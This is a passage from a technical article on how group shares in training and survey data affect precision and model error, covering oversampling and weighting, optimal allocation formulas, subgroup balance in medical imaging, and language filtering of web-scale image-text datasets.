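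| Compromise | 669 | 331 | 806 | 3.5 | 3.8 | 5.4 |
| Equal | 500 | 500 | 610 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 4.4 |

Going from proportional to equal shares widens the margin of error for the population by about one point and narrows it for B by more than five points. The compromise gives B most of that gain, with less than half the loss for the population. Kalton and colleagues find a similar pattern for a country with eight provinces, where the largest has 33% of the population and the smallest two have 2% each. With 5,000 households split equally among the provinces, the effective sample size for national estimates falls to 2,825. Kish's compromise keeps it at about 4,100 and still raises the samples in the two smallest provinces from 100 households each to 411.

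The calculation assumes equal variance within groups, and Kalton and colleagues warn against using it where that assumption is badly wrong. In one of their examples, 80% of people live in a region where 5% have some characteristic, and 20% live in a region where half do. Answers vary much more in the small region, so equal samples from the two regions estimate the national rate with about 8% less variance than proportional samples. Over-representing a small community may therefore not make the overall estimate any less precise if that community's data are also the most varied.

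### What surveys do

Survey statisticians routinely oversample small groups and weight the answers afterwards. Over the years, the CDC's *National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES)* in the US has oversampled groups including Black, Hispanic and Asian people, older adults and people with low incomes. The CDC says this makes the estimates for these groups more reliable.

NHANES plans 5,000 examinations a year, and the targets in its *Sample Design Tables 2025-2026* lie between proportional and equal shares. The table compares the plan with proportional and equal allocation. The effective sizes in the last row come from the variance formula above.

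| Group | Share of population | Proportional | Planned | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Hispanic Black | 11.6% | 580 | 1,075 | 1,667 |
| Hispanic | 18.9% | 945 | 1,175 | 1,667 |
| Everyone else | 69.5% | 3,475 | 2,750 | 1,667 |
| Effective size for the nation | | 5,000 | about 4,600 | about 3,100 |

The plan nearly doubles the number of Black participants and reduces the effective sample size by about 8%. That reduction reflects only the weights for these three groups. The real survey loses more precision because its sampling rates also differ by age and it examines people in a limited number of places.

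Other parts of a survey's design can reduce precision more than oversampling does. According to *Developing the design of a continuous national health survey for New Zealand*, unequal sampling of different areas multiplied the variance of estimates for the whole population by 1.12. Choosing one person per household, which gives people in large households a smaller chance of selection, multiplied it by 1.29.

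The National Center for Health Statistics can compute weights for NHANES because it knows each person's chance of selection. It starts with one divided by that chance, adjusts for people who didn't respond, and then scales the weights to match known population totals. A curator who collects photographs from the web usually doesn't know each photograph's chance of selection. The curator can still scale each group to a known total, but that won't correct a bias within a group, such as B's photographs coming mostly from tourists.

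### When weighting fails

With equal shares of *K* groups the variance can't grow by more than a factor of *K*, because the sum of the squared shares is at most one. For two groups, 1,000 examples always keep an effective size of at least 500. Weighting is far more expensive when a dataset has too few examples from a large group. Kalton and colleagues give a formula that works for any set of weights $w_j$:

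$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_j w_j\right)^2}{\sum_j w_j^2}$$

If B makes up half the population but only 10 of the 1,000 examples, matching the population requires giving each of those ten a weight of 50 and each of the others a weight of about 0.5. Photographs of ten people then account for half of every estimate, and the effective sample size is about 40. Weighting can't correct a dataset that has no examples from B.

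Survey statisticians sometimes trim the largest weights, accepting some bias in return for less variance. In *Survey design and analysis considerations when utilizing misclassified sampling strata*, Mitani, Mercaldo and colleagues (2021) capped the weights at the 90th percentile for a survey of patients' trust in the healthcare system. This reduced the standard errors and hardly changed the estimates.

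They mainly examined mislabelled groups. The survey had used hospital records to oversample ethnic minorities, and the records were often wrong. At one medical centre, 53% of the respondents recorded as Hispanic described themselves as Hispanic. For the category "other", the figure was 28%. At the 53% rate, only about 265 of 500 people recorded as Hispanic would describe themselves that way.

Mitani and colleagues then simulated a population of 100,000 with similar labelling errors and drew samples of 2,500, either at random or with 500 people from each of five recorded groups. Hispanic people made up 2% of this population. The standard error of the estimated difference in trust between Hispanic and White people was 0.87 with random samples, 0.41 with equal samples, and 0.47 with equal samples after weighting. Oversampling therefore helped despite the errors. But the gain shrank towards zero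 as the researchers raised the share of mislabelled people to half, because balancing a sample on nearly random labels is close to sampling at random.

The analysis needed weights only when the errors were related to trust in the healthcare system. When they were unrelated, the unweighted analysis was just as accurate on average and more precise. In the real records, error rates differed between people who trusted the system and people who didn't, and when the simulation included this difference, the unweighted analysis was badly biased. Its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value for Asian people only 68% of the time, compared with 92% for the weighted analysis. The weights worked because they were based on the recorded groups, which had determined each person's chance of selection. A curator who later discovers wrong labels should therefore keep the original ones for calculating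 the weights.

*Variables appended to ABS frames* examines the demographic details that data vendors attach to lists of addresses. It distinguishes between oversampling's nominal gain, which is the number of extra group members, and its effective gain, which accounts for unequal weights and wrong labels. The effective gain is the figure to check before paying for more data.

### Weights in model training

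The same variance factor appears when someone fits a model. In the regression that Holstege and colleagues analyse, the part of the expected error due to limited data is

$$\sigma^2\left[\frac{p^2}{q_B} + \frac{(1-p)^2}{1-q_B}\right]\frac{d+1}{n}$$

where *d* is the number of features, σ² is now the variance of the noise in the outcome, and *p* is the total weight given to group B. For a dataset with equal shares and a *p* of 0.1, the bracket equals 1.64, exactly as before.

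Holstege and colleagues use this to argue that weights which fully restore the population's proportions are usually not the best for a limited dataset. Full correction removes bias but raises variance, so the best weights lie between the population's shares and the dataset's. For 1,000 examples split equally between two groups, with 50 features and average outcomes that differ by one standard deviation of the noise, their formula gives a best total weight for B of about 17%, compared with its population share of 10%. With 100,000 examples, the best weight is almost exactly 10%. If the groups' average outcomes don't differ, there is no bias to remove and weighting only adds variance.

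Weighting examples can fail for a different reason in large neural networks. Training repeatedly adjusts the network to reduce its total error on the examples, and weighting an example makes its error count for more. But a large enough network can eventually fit every example almost perfectly, and weighting has little effect when the errors are close to zero.

Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a small network on images of four handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. Without loss weights, the network could tell the two common digits apart by step 40 of training, but the two rare ones only by step 183. With weights, it had learned all the distinctions by about step 70. In their simplified mathematical model, weights change the order of learning but not the final result, so they help if training stops early. *Thumb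 on the Scale* (2025) cites earlier findings that weights affect larger models less than smaller ones.

Weighting therefore works reliably for estimating averages but much less reliably for training large networks. If a curator gives a small group half of the dataset, a large network trained to convergence may learn as if the group made up about half of the data, whatever the weights.

### Pools, budgets and additions

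How much a curator gives up for equal shares also depends on where the examples come from. Curators often select from a fixed pool. Suppose it has 9,000 photographs from A and 1,000 from B. The largest selection with equal shares has 2,000 photographs, so the curator has to discard 8,000 from A. For estimating the population average, the effective sample size falls from 10,000 to about 1,220.

Discarding photographs of the larger group doesn't help B, which has 1,000 either way. Even a curator who wants both groups to count equally does better to keep the whole pool and weight the examples. For an average that gives each group half the weight, the full pool has an effective size of 3,600, compared with 2,000 for the balanced selection. Cutting the pool makes sense if storage, labelling or training costs limit the number of examples, or if the curator expects weights to have no effect on the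 model.

When the number of examples is limited, each extra example from B takes the place of one from A. In the Californian census experiment by Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard, described earlier, selecting for spread made the racial mix much more equal and raised a simple model's error in predicting income by about 1%, from 0.792 to 0.799. Lost precision probably explains little of this increase. Training on all of the roughly 157,000 records, five times as many, gave an error of 0.791, so the model already had about as much data as it could use. Selecting for spread also changed the mix of working hours and other features, and the researchers didn't weight the sample back to match the population.

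Collecting new data on a fixed budget creates the same conflict. NHANES can examine only a limited number of people a year, so when it starts to oversample a new group, its samples of other groups shrink. The National Center for Health Statistics warns that some of these samples can become too small for reliable trends. Finding members of a small group can also be expensive. *Methods for oversampling rare subpopulations in social surveys* (2009) describes this as a major challenge when they can't be identified in advance. A survey that screens people at random has to contact about 5,000 to find 500 members of a group that makes up 10% of the population, and 25,000 if the group makes up 2%. Because screening uses up part of the budget, equal shares then reduce the total size of the dataset as well as the large group's share.

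The conflict is much milder when a curator can add examples without removing any. Starting from 900 photographs of A and 100 of B, adding 800 of B makes the groups equal. The raw shares are then at a distance of 0.40 from the population's, as in any other balanced dataset. But the weighted estimate of the population average becomes slightly more precise, as its effective sample size rises from 1,000 to about 1,098. The original proportional dataset also remains available. A model trained on all 1,800 photographs without weights would still learn from the altered mix, and this example doesn't show which mix gives the lowest error.

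An addition is free in this sense only if the curator couldn't have used the money or effort for something else. If the curator had instead used it to add 800 photographs in the population's proportions, the effective size would have been 1,800. A community archive's donation of its own photographs is a clearer example of a free addition, because the curator can't exchange them for photographs of other people.

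### The three meanings of coverage compared

The table sets the three meanings of coverage against the two concepts of diversity, using the dataset's raw shares without weights.

| Meaning of coverage | Egalitarian diversity | Representative diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution matching | Conflicts if groups differ in size in the population and the features include group membership. Without that feature, it conflicts only if the change in shares alters the mix of the other features. | Agrees if both use the same reference population and the features identify the groups. Correct group shares alone don't guarantee a match. |
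| Spread coverage | Depends on where the groups lie in the feature space and which examples are available. | Depends on the same things. Selection for spread tends to reduce the share of a group with many near-duplicates. |
| Minimum-count coverage | Agrees if the minimum applies to the same groups and the dataset has room for *K* times the minimum. | Depends on the size of the dataset. It conflicts if a proportional share leaves the smallest group below the minimum. |

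## Which group shares give a model the lowest error?

Equal group shares usually make a survey's estimates for a whole population less precise. A trained model, however, makes a separate prediction for each photograph or patient, so its average error depends on the size of each group in the population and the errors within it. In *Representation Matters*, Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021) derived the group shares that minimise this average for a dataset of fixed size. In the simplest case, the best shares lie between the population's shares and equal shares.

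### Three parts of a group's error

The derivation starts from an assumption about how error falls as a dataset grows. For group *g*, the error is

$$E_g = c_g\,n_g^{-p} + t_g\,n^{-q} + \delta_g$$

Here $n_g$ is the number of training examples from the group, and *n* is the total from all groups. The first term falls only when the curator adds examples from group *g*, while the second falls with examples from any group. The third is a floor that more data can't lower, perhaps because some outcomes are unpredictable. The group's error constant, $c_g$, is large if the model needs a lot of the group's own data. If the exponent *p* is 1, doubling the group's examples halves the first term. If *p* is 0.5, halving it takes four times as many examples.

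If a curator trains a separate model for each group, other groups' data don't help and the second term disappears. If group membership makes no difference to the task, the first term disappears and any shares work equally well. Rolf and colleagues also describe a case in between, a linear model in which *d* features affect the outcome in the same way for everyone but each group has its own average level. With noise of variance σ², a group's expected squared error is

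$$\sigma^2\left(1 + \frac{1}{n_g} + O\!\left(\frac{d}{n}\right)\right)$$

The 1 is the minimum error, which comes from the noise. The $1/n_g$ term is the error in estimating the group's level, and only examples from that group reduce it. The last term, of order *d*/*n*, is the error in estimating the effects of the features, and examples from every group reduce it.

### The best shares on average

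Let $\gamma_g$ be the group's share of the population. The average error is the sum of $\gamma_g E_g$ over the groups. Since *n* is fixed, the second and third terms stay the same whatever the shares, so the curator only has to minimise

$$\sum_g \gamma_g\, c_g\, n_g^{-p}$$

One more example from group *g* reduces this sum by about $p\,\gamma_g c_g\, n_g^{-(p+1)}$. If the reduction were larger for one group than for another, the curator could lower the average error by swapping an example from the second group for one from the first. At the best allocation the reductions are therefore equal, which makes $n_g$ proportional to $(\gamma_g c_g)^{1/(p+1)}$. As a share of the dataset, this is

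$$\alpha_g = \frac{(\gamma_g c_g)^{1/(p+1)}}{\sum_h (\gamma_h c_h)^{1/(p+1)}}$$

Dataset size doesn't appear in the formula, so the best shares are the same for 1,000 examples as for a million. This is guaranteed only if every group has the same exponent.

If a population is 90% A and 10% B, and the exponent and error constants are all 1, the best shares are proportional to the square roots of 0.9 and 0.1. These are 0.949 and 0.316, so A gets 75% of the examples and B gets 25%. The table assumes 1,000 examples and shows only the first term of the error, since the other two don't depend on the shares.

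| Shares of A and B | Error for A | Error for B | Average error | Worst-group error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional, 90/10 | 0.0011 | 0.0100 | 0.0020 | 0.010 |
| Best on average, 75/25 | 0.0013 | 0.0040 | 0.0016 | 0.004 |
| Equal, 50/50 | 0.0020 | 0.0020 | 0.0020 | 0.002 |

Proportional and equal shares give the same average error, and a 75/25 split lowers it by a fifth. Starting from proportional shares, one more example from B lowers the average nine times as much as one more from A, and the reverse is true starting from equal shares. With an exponent of 1 and error constants of 1, proportional and equal shares both give an average error of *K*/*n* for *K* groups of any size, so the tie doesn't depend on the 90/10 split.

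In this example, equal shares (egalitarian diversity) give the lowest worst-group error, which is the error on the group for which the model performs worst. Neither egalitarian nor representative diversity gives the lowest average error.

When the error constants are equal, the formula gives any group smaller than 1/*K* of the population at least its population share. Some larger groups also get more than their population share. For example, if four groups make up 68, 30, 1 and 1% of the population, the best shares are about 52, 35, 6 and 6%. The second group's share rises even though it was already above an equal share of 25%.

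### Why a population average needs different shares

Proportional shares gave the most precise estimate of a single population average when the groups had equal variance. The two results are compatible because a group's population share enters the two calculations differently.

Suppose a curator estimates the average number of people in a photograph separately for A and B, and the variance within each group is 1. The curator can combine the two estimates into one figure for the population, or use each group's estimate to predict the number of people in new photographs from that group. The variance of the combined figure, *V*, follows the earlier formula, which squares the population shares. The average squared error that the estimates add to the predictions, *L*, doesn't square them:

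$$L = \sum_g \frac{\gamma_g}{n_g}$$

In the combined figure, an error in B's estimate is multiplied by 0.1 before squaring, so its square counts for a hundredth as much. In the predictions, every photograph from B gets the full error, and the 10% is just the share of photographs that come from B. Errors for A and B can also cancel in the combined figure, but a prediction that is too high for a photograph from A doesn't offset one that is too low for a photograph from B.

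With 1,000 examples, *V* is 0.0010 for proportional (90/10) shares, 0.0011 for 75/25 and 0.0016 for equal shares. *L* is 0.0020, 0.0016 and 0.0020, respectively. Moving from 90/10 to 75/25 therefore makes the population figure slightly less precise but noticeably improves the predictions.

If the variances differ, *V* is lowest when each group's share is proportional to its population share times its standard deviation. Rolf and colleagues prove this for estimating a fixed model's average loss, which is itself a population average. A curator may therefore need different shares for training and testing. If the model's losses vary about equally within each group, a test set for measuring average error should stay close to the population's shares.

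### How much the exponent and the constants matter

The exponent of 1 in the example makes a group's own data very valuable. The next table changes the exponent but keeps the 90/10 population and equal constants. It again covers only the part of the error that depends on the shares.

| Exponent | B's best share | Average error above the minimum, proportional shares | Average error above the minimum, equal shares | Fall in B's error from proportional to equal shares |
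|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 19% | 3% | 15% | 55% |
| 0.2 | 14% | 0.2% | 7% | 28% |

When the exponent is low, proportional shares come very close to the lowest average error. Equal shares still reduce B's error substantially, which the average error doesn't show, so a curator who cares about the worst-off group has a reason to use them.

The error constants can matter just as much. If the exponent is 1 again but B's constant is 4 instead of 1, perhaps because B's photographs are more varied, B's best share for average error rises from 25% to 40%. Equal shares no longer minimise worst-group error, because 500 examples from each group leave an error of 0.002 for A and 0.008 for B. To minimise it, the curator has to give B 80% of the dataset, which makes both groups' errors 0.005. The average error is then also 0.005, twice its minimum of 0.0025.

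### The original experiments

Rolf and colleagues tested their account on five datasets, each with two groups. The datasets contained pictures of animals and vehicles, photographs of skin lesions, book reviews, records of online courses, and the Adult census records. For each dataset, they fixed the training set size, varied one group's share from 0 to 100%, and repeated each setting ten times.

Average error changed little across the middle range of group shares, but each group's own error could change considerably. For the animals and vehicles, average error rose sharply only when animals made up less than 10% or more than 80% of the training set. For skin lesions, it rose sharply when patients aged 55 or over made up less than 20%. Weighting small groups more heavily, or training to minimise the worst group's error directly, helped most when a group had a tiny share, but both methods helped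 less than choosing good shares.

The fitted exponents were far below 1, at about 0.5 for animals and vehicles and between 0.02 and 0.21 for the groups in the other four datasets. The fits were unstable, and Rolf and colleagues warn against reading much into individual values. Even so, the low exponents suggest that a curator should usually expect a smaller gain than the 20% in the worked example.

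They also used the account to plan a new training set. They fitted it to a pilot sample of 2,500 history and 2,500 fantasy reviews, then chose the shares that minimised the worst group's predicted error. On average, these shares gave a lower worst-group error than either proportional or equal shares, without increasing average error. But the recommended share for one genre varied between pilot samples. It ranged from almost nothing to 4% for a new set of 5,000 reviews and from almost nothing to 82% for one of 40,000, so a pilot is a poor guide to a much larger collection.

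Adding training data can worsen a model's performance. In one experiment, 7,401 of the 16,965 skin images in the training set came from a single study that contained only benign lesions. Removing them raised the area under the curve (AUC) on images from the other studies from 0.890 to 0.905. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random malignant case above a random benign one. Under the three-term formula, adding those 7,401 images could only have lowered the error.

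### Men's and women's chest X-rays

In *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020) trained a neural network to recognise 14 chest diseases from X-rays, with women making up 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the training images. Each training set contained 48,568 images, and the researchers gave men and women the same number of cases of each disease. They repeated the experiment with 20 random splits and tested on men and women separately.

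Models trained only on images of one sex did worse on the other. When one sex supplied 25% of the images, average performance for that sex was significantly lower than with an even split. But an even split did not perform significantly worse for either sex than the same number of images drawn entirely from that sex. This fits an error term that falls steeply at first as a group's own data grows and then flattens, with data from the other sex compensating for the images removed. Performance was also lower for an under-represented sex in a second X-ray collection and with two other network designs.

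Larrazabal and colleagues concluded that designers of medical datasets should prioritize diversity. Later results are less consistent. *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) cites studies by Weng and colleagues (2023) and Čevora and colleagues (2025) in which performance on women's medical images stayed the same, or sometimes fell, as women's share of the training data rose. In its own chest X-ray experiments, the sex balance of the training data also had almost no effect.

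A difference in design could explain much of this. Larrazabal and colleagues started with a network trained on everyday photographs, so when the training set had no women, the network learned nothing from women's X-rays. Alloula and colleagues first trained a base model on 33,237 chest X-rays of both sexes and varied the shares only during fine-tuning, so even a model fine-tuned on men alone had already learned from thousands of women's X-rays. Their result is useful for a hospital that adapts an existing model, but it doesn't show that a developer could have left women out from the start.

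### Groups that look alike inside the model

Alloula and colleagues wanted to know why shares matter for some groups and not for others. They divided each of four datasets into two groups in several ways, by attributes such as sex, age or scanner type. For each division, they made 11 fine-tuning sets of equal size in which one group's share rose from 0 to 100% in ten-point steps. They fine-tuned nine models for each setting and fitted a straight line to each group's results.

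The table shows how much a group's balanced accuracy rose, according to the fitted lines, as its share went from 0 to 100%. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the accuracy on positive cases and the accuracy on negative ones. These results come from fine-tuning the whole model. Random divisions serve as a check, because their true effect should be zero.

| Dataset and task | Division | Gain in percentage points |
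|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, fluid around the lungs | Frontal or side view | 3.4 |
| | Portable or fixed scanner | 2.6 |
| | Age | 0.9 |
| | Sex | 0.4 |
| | White or non-White | −0.3 |
| | Random | 0.0 |
| Skin images, malignant lesions | Source of the image | 12.9 |
| | Place on the body | 8.2 |
| | Sex | 5.8 |
| | Age | 4.9 |
| | Random | −1.0 |
| Online comments, toxicity | Mentions sexual orientation | 9.4 |
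| | Mentions race | 3.7 |
| | Mentions gender | 2.3 |
| | Random | 0.8 |

Sex made almost no difference for chest X-rays but a clear difference for skin images, perhaps partly because the base model for skin images was trained on only 2,000 pictures.

Three common explanations didn't consistently predict these differences: that a group was rare in the base model's data, that the base model performed poorly on it, or that the groups had different proportions of positive cases. However, the last two correlated strongly with the effect of group shares in the online comments (coefficients of 0.93 and −0.95).

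Alloula and colleagues propose that group shares matter when the groups are far apart in the model's learned features. Their proposal extends the earlier algebra to learned features. If men's and women's X-rays have the same distribution of learned features, swapping one for the other barely changes the model's training data.

They compare groups only among examples with the same correct answer, so that a difference in disease rates doesn't count as a difference in features. They also prove a limit for a model whose features stay fixed while its last layer learns. If the groups are within a distance ε of each other for each answer, changing the shares changes a group's accuracy by at most

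$$2\varepsilon + \text{the change in overall accuracy}$$

The reasoning is that a group's accuracy on each answer can differ from everyone's by at most ε, both before and after the change.

This limit holds for balanced accuracy. Alloula and colleagues state it for accuracy in general, but it holds for ordinary accuracy only if the groups have the same proportion of positive cases. Suppose the features are useless, 80% of group A is ill and 20% of group B is ill. A model trained only on A would call everyone ill, and one trained only on B would call everyone healthy. Switching the training data from A to B would lower accuracy for A from 80% to 20%, although ε is zero and overall accuracy on equal numbers from both groups stays at 50%.

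For example, the researchers trained a model to tell odd from even using handwritten digits coloured red or green. In the model's learned features, digits below five were about twice as far from the higher digits as red digits were from green ones. Leaving one colour out of the training data hardly affected accuracy on that colour, but leaving out the low or high digits sharply reduced accuracy on those digits.

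Across the three real datasets, divisions with greater separation tended to have larger effects. The correlation persisted when the researchers trained models from scratch, with coefficients between 0.33 and 0.93 across the datasets and the two fuller kinds of training. They also tried to test directly whether separation causes the effects by penalising it while training the base model. Separation fell by about 13%, and the gain in accuracy from 0 to 100% fell from about one point to zero. This supports the explanation, but both changes are small.

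A curator can measure the separation between groups before collecting more data. For two large X-ray models, each trained on more than a million images, the measurements suggested balancing scanner type and camera view first. Doing so raised average group accuracy by two to three points, while balancing sex or race had little effect. The measurement depends on how the curator draws the groups. Even if the distance between White and non-White patients is small, one community within the non-White group may be far from everyone else.

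Alloula and colleagues also tried to fit the three-term formula to their X-ray results. For one sex, the estimated parameter that sets the group's error constant was 278, with a standard deviation of 647. They attribute the instability to groups whose error hardly changed with their share of the training data, leaving no curve to fit.

### Adding patients from other hospitals

So far, each extra example from a group has come from the same source as the rest, but curators who need more data often have to take it from another source. Tan, Shen and Chen (2026) studied this in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, using intensive-care records from 12 US hospitals. For each hospital, they trained a model on 1,000 of its patients and tested it on 400. They then added 1,000 more patients, either from the same hospital or from one of the others, and measured the change in accuracy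 for each ethnic group.

At one hospital, adding patients from any source improved accuracy overall and for White and Black patients, but almost always lowered it for patients recorded as "Other". The table gives the average change, in percentage points, for the best, median and worst sources.

| Group | Best source | Median source | Worst source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | +4.2 | +0.6 | −4.1 |
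| Other | +6.1 | +1.2 | −3.4 |
| White | +2.3 | +0.7 | −3.4 |

The researchers found no statistically significant relationship between the change in a group's share and the change in the model's accuracy on that group. Adding only patients from the target group didn't reliably help either, and larger additions weren't reliably better than smaller ones. How closely a source's patients resembled those at the target hospital also didn't predict the gains.

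Small samples make these results hard to interpret. Patients recorded as "Other" made up about 5% of patients at the hospital where they fared worst, so a test set of 400 would include only about 20 of them, and each would change the group's accuracy by five percentage points. The best and worst of 12 noisy results will also differ widely even if every source is equally good. The experiment therefore shows that a larger share does not guarantee better accuracy, but it is weaker evidence that a particular source harms a particular group.

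The same caution applies to a second dataset, from a single Boston hospital, where the researchers treated types of admission as separate sources. Adding emergency patients to the data on urgent admissions lowered accuracy for Black patients by 4.2 points and raised it for White patients by 1.6 points. Black patients made up 10% of emergency admissions and 2% of urgent ones, so their accuracy fell as their share of the training data rose. But the urgent group contained only 17 Black patients, so a single patient can change their accuracy by almost six percentage points.

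Tan and colleagues found one quantity that tracked accuracy: the gap between the proportion of a group for whom the model predicted the outcome and the proportion who actually had it. Adding data that narrowed this gap tended to improve the model's accuracy for the group. The link is partly arithmetic, because a model that predicts the outcome for 30% of a group when only 10% have it must be wrong about at least 20% of the group. A curator can't calculate the new gap until after adding the data, retraining the model and testing it on patients with known outcomes, so the gap is more useful for checking an addition than for choosing one.

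Tan and colleagues also calibrated the models, adjusting their predicted probabilities afterwards to match observed rates. Combined with the best source, calibration raised the gain for "Other" patients from 6.1 to 8.7 points. With the worst source, it increased their loss from 3.4 to 13.0 points. They write that the combination improved worst-case results on average, but their figures show this only for White patients.

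### Equal numbers of unequal examples

The three-term formula treats all examples from a group as interchangeable. Neto, Damer and colleagues challenge this for face recognition in *Balancing Beyond Discrete Categories* (2025). They used a classifier to score how strongly each face matched four ethnic labels, and averaged the scores for each person. A dataset with equal numbers of people under each label could still be unequal in these scores. Removing people with high scores for their own label reduced performance much faster than removing people with low scores.

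They then removed between 3.5% and 50% of the people in the dataset. In one version of their method, each step takes the label with the lowest average score and removes the lowest-scoring person under it. Across more than 65 trained models, this kind of selection gave fairer and more accurate results than removing the same number of people at random while keeping the labels balanced. Some of the reduced datasets matched or beat the full one.

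This method improves a measure of balance between groups by removing people whom the classifier scores as atypical of their group. Some of them are mislabeled, as Neto and colleagues point out, but others could belong to more than one of the four categories. A curator who wants to represent variety within each community has reason to keep those people, and would need to test accuracy on them separately before using the method.

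### Is balance the only robust choice?

Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked in *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* whether a model needs equal shares to perform well across groups. They define each group by the correct answer and another attribute. In one dataset, the task is to tell waterbirds from land birds, and each kind appears against water or land, making four groups. If most waterbirds in the training set appear against water, a model can learn to rely on the background and fail on the exceptions.

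They first calculated accuracy for an idealised model with normally distributed features and unlimited data. With equal shares, average accuracy over the four groups was 0.921. Across more than 100,000 other combinations of shares, the best tenth scored at least 0.918, within 0.003 of the balanced dataset. None could score higher than the balanced dataset in this calculation, because the model maximises accuracy on its training mix and the test mix was balanced.

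Average accuracy again hides larger differences between groups. If the two groups whose background matches the bird each make up 30% of the training set and the other two each make up 20%, the same formulas give an average accuracy of 0.920, only 0.001 below the balanced dataset. But accuracy for the worst groups falls from 0.921 to 0.906, so their error rises by about a fifth.

Pan and colleagues trained models on 343 combinations of group shares for each of four datasets, three of images and one of online comments. The best tenth included many unequal combinations, and some scored higher than equal shares. With so many models, a few would probably beat the one trained on equal shares by chance, so the safer conclusion is that many combinations perform about equally well.

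They also used their formulas to calculate which change in shares should raise average accuracy fastest. They chose three cases where this change differed from moving towards balance, and in those cases it raised accuracy faster. In another test, they started with a badly skewed set of bird pictures and repeated examples to reach either equal shares or the calculated ones. Worst-group accuracy was 0.366 with equal shares and 0.541 with the calculated shares. They also report an improvement from discarding examples, but their figures for the balanced version can't be right, because the average accuracy (0.777) is lower than the worst-group accuracy (0.837).

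These groups are defined partly by the correct answer, so balancing them requires more than equal numbers of men and women. If a medical dataset is half men and half women, but 80% of the men are ill and 80% of the women are healthy, a model can learn to use sex as a sign of illness. Larrazabal and colleagues avoided this by giving both sexes the same number of cases of each disease.

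## What happened when large image-text datasets were made culturally broader?

The experiments described so far varied the shares of a few labelled groups. The largest image datasets hold billions of photographs from the web, with no record of which groups they show, so curators can't set group shares directly. They broaden or narrow these datasets mainly by choosing which caption languages to keep and how closely a caption must match its image. Since 2024, several teams have trained models on broader and narrower versions of the same web data.

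### Training on captions

An image-text model consists of two neural networks. One turns an image into an embedding, and the other does the same for a text. Pretraining, the long first stage of training, adjusts both networks until each image's embedding lies close to that of its own caption and far from those of other captions. OpenAI's CLIP made this approach popular. SigLIP, a variant from Google, takes a batch of pairs and gives every combination of an image *i* and a caption *j* the loss

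$$\log\left(1 + e^{\,z_{ij}\,(b - t\,s_{ij})}\right)$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity of the two embeddings, $z_{ij}$ is 1 if the pair matches and −1 if it doesn't, and *t* and *b* are also learned in training. If *t* is 10 and *b* is 5, a matching pair has a loss of 0.05 at a similarity of 0.8 and 3.05 at a similarity of 0.2. For a mismatched pair, the two losses are swapped.

The finished model can name what a picture shows without any labelled examples, which is called zero-shot classification. The user embeds a phrase such as "a photo of a stove" for each possible answer and picks the phrase whose embedding is closest to the image's.

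Many web captions have little to do with their pictures, so developers filter the pairs before training. For CLIP and many later models, they kept only English captions. Another common filter uses an existing CLIP model to score how well each caption fits its image and discards the pairs with low scores. If that model learned mostly from English, this filter also tends to discard captions in other languages. In *Multilingual Diversity Improves Vision-Language Representations*, Nguyen, Wallingford and colleagues (2024) estimate that English captions make up about a third of a random web crawl but most of the pairs with the highest scores.

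Filtering a dataset by language also changes which parts of the world its images come from. *Where Do Images Come From?* (Basu, Bahl and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to find place names in the captions of three large datasets, for 20 common subjects such as houses and flags. Among English captions that named a place, 48.0% referred to the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada, 3.8% to African countries and 1.8% to South American ones. In Spanish captions from one of the datasets, South America's share was 26.4%. The number of images from a country correlated strongly with its GDP (0.82). The method misses images whose captions name no place, and people may be less likely to name the country when they photograph their own street.

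### Where a benchmark's pictures come from

ImageNet is the standard test of whether a model can name the main object in a photograph. Nguyen and colleagues cite a finding that 53% of its images come from the United States and Great Britain. The images in COCO, a standard test of matching pictures with captions, have a similar geographic distribution.

Two other collections were designed to sample more widely. Dollar Street has 38,479 photographs of household items in 63 countries, each labeled with the household's monthly income. GeoDE has 61,940 photographs of 40 kinds of object, taken for the project by people in six world regions. Researchers also use 1,542 photographs from the Google Landmarks collection, which show 884 landmarks in 84 countries.

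A benchmark score is an average over the benchmark's pictures, so researchers who choose a benchmark also choose a reference population, usually without saying so. Suppose a new training set lowers accuracy by 2 points on photographs from North America and Europe and raises it by 6 points on photographs from elsewhere. The overall score would fall by 0.4 points on a benchmark with 80% of its pictures from North America and Europe, but rise by 4.4 points on one with only 20%.

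A dataset with images from many countries can still be used in ways that reflect Western assumptions. The usual zero-shot test on Dollar Street uses only the 96 topics that map to ImageNet classes. *Culture Affordance Atlas* (2025) criticises benchmarks whose Western-centric categories merge culturally important objects into generic ones. It relabels Dollar Street by each object's function and gives culturally specific items their own names.

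### English-only against global data

In *No Filter*, Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024) isolated the effect of the English filter by training small SigLIP models on three versions of a Google web collection: only the image-text pairs with English captions, pairs in all languages, and the same global pairs with every caption machine-translated into English. They trained three models on each version. Each model saw 10 billion pairs, so those trained on the global versions saw fewer pairs whose captions were originally in English. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

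| Test | English only | Global | Global, translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dollar Street | 48.5 | 48.8 | 50.0 |
| GeoDE | 91.8 | 92.0 | 92.8 |
| Landmarks | 43.8 | 46.2 | 49.5 |
| ImageNet | 70.4 | 66.8 | 68.2 |
| COCO, finding the caption for an image | 59.3 | 55.8 | 54.0 |

All the differences between the first and last columns are statistically significant. Without translation, the gains on Dollar Street and GeoDE were 0.3 and 0.2 points, both within the margin of error. The class names in these tests are in English, so the untranslated model was at a disadvantage.

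Pouget and colleagues report that the English-only models tended to mistake landmarks for similar ones in English-speaking countries, for example labelling the Milad Tower in Iran as Canada's CN Tower. On Dollar Street, translated global data raised accuracy for South America and Africa but lowered it for North America and Europe. The accuracy gap between the richest and poorest households shrank from 32.5 points to 27.4. The English filter raised scores on ImageNet and COCO, so a curator who looked only at those benchmarks would have concluded that it improved the model.

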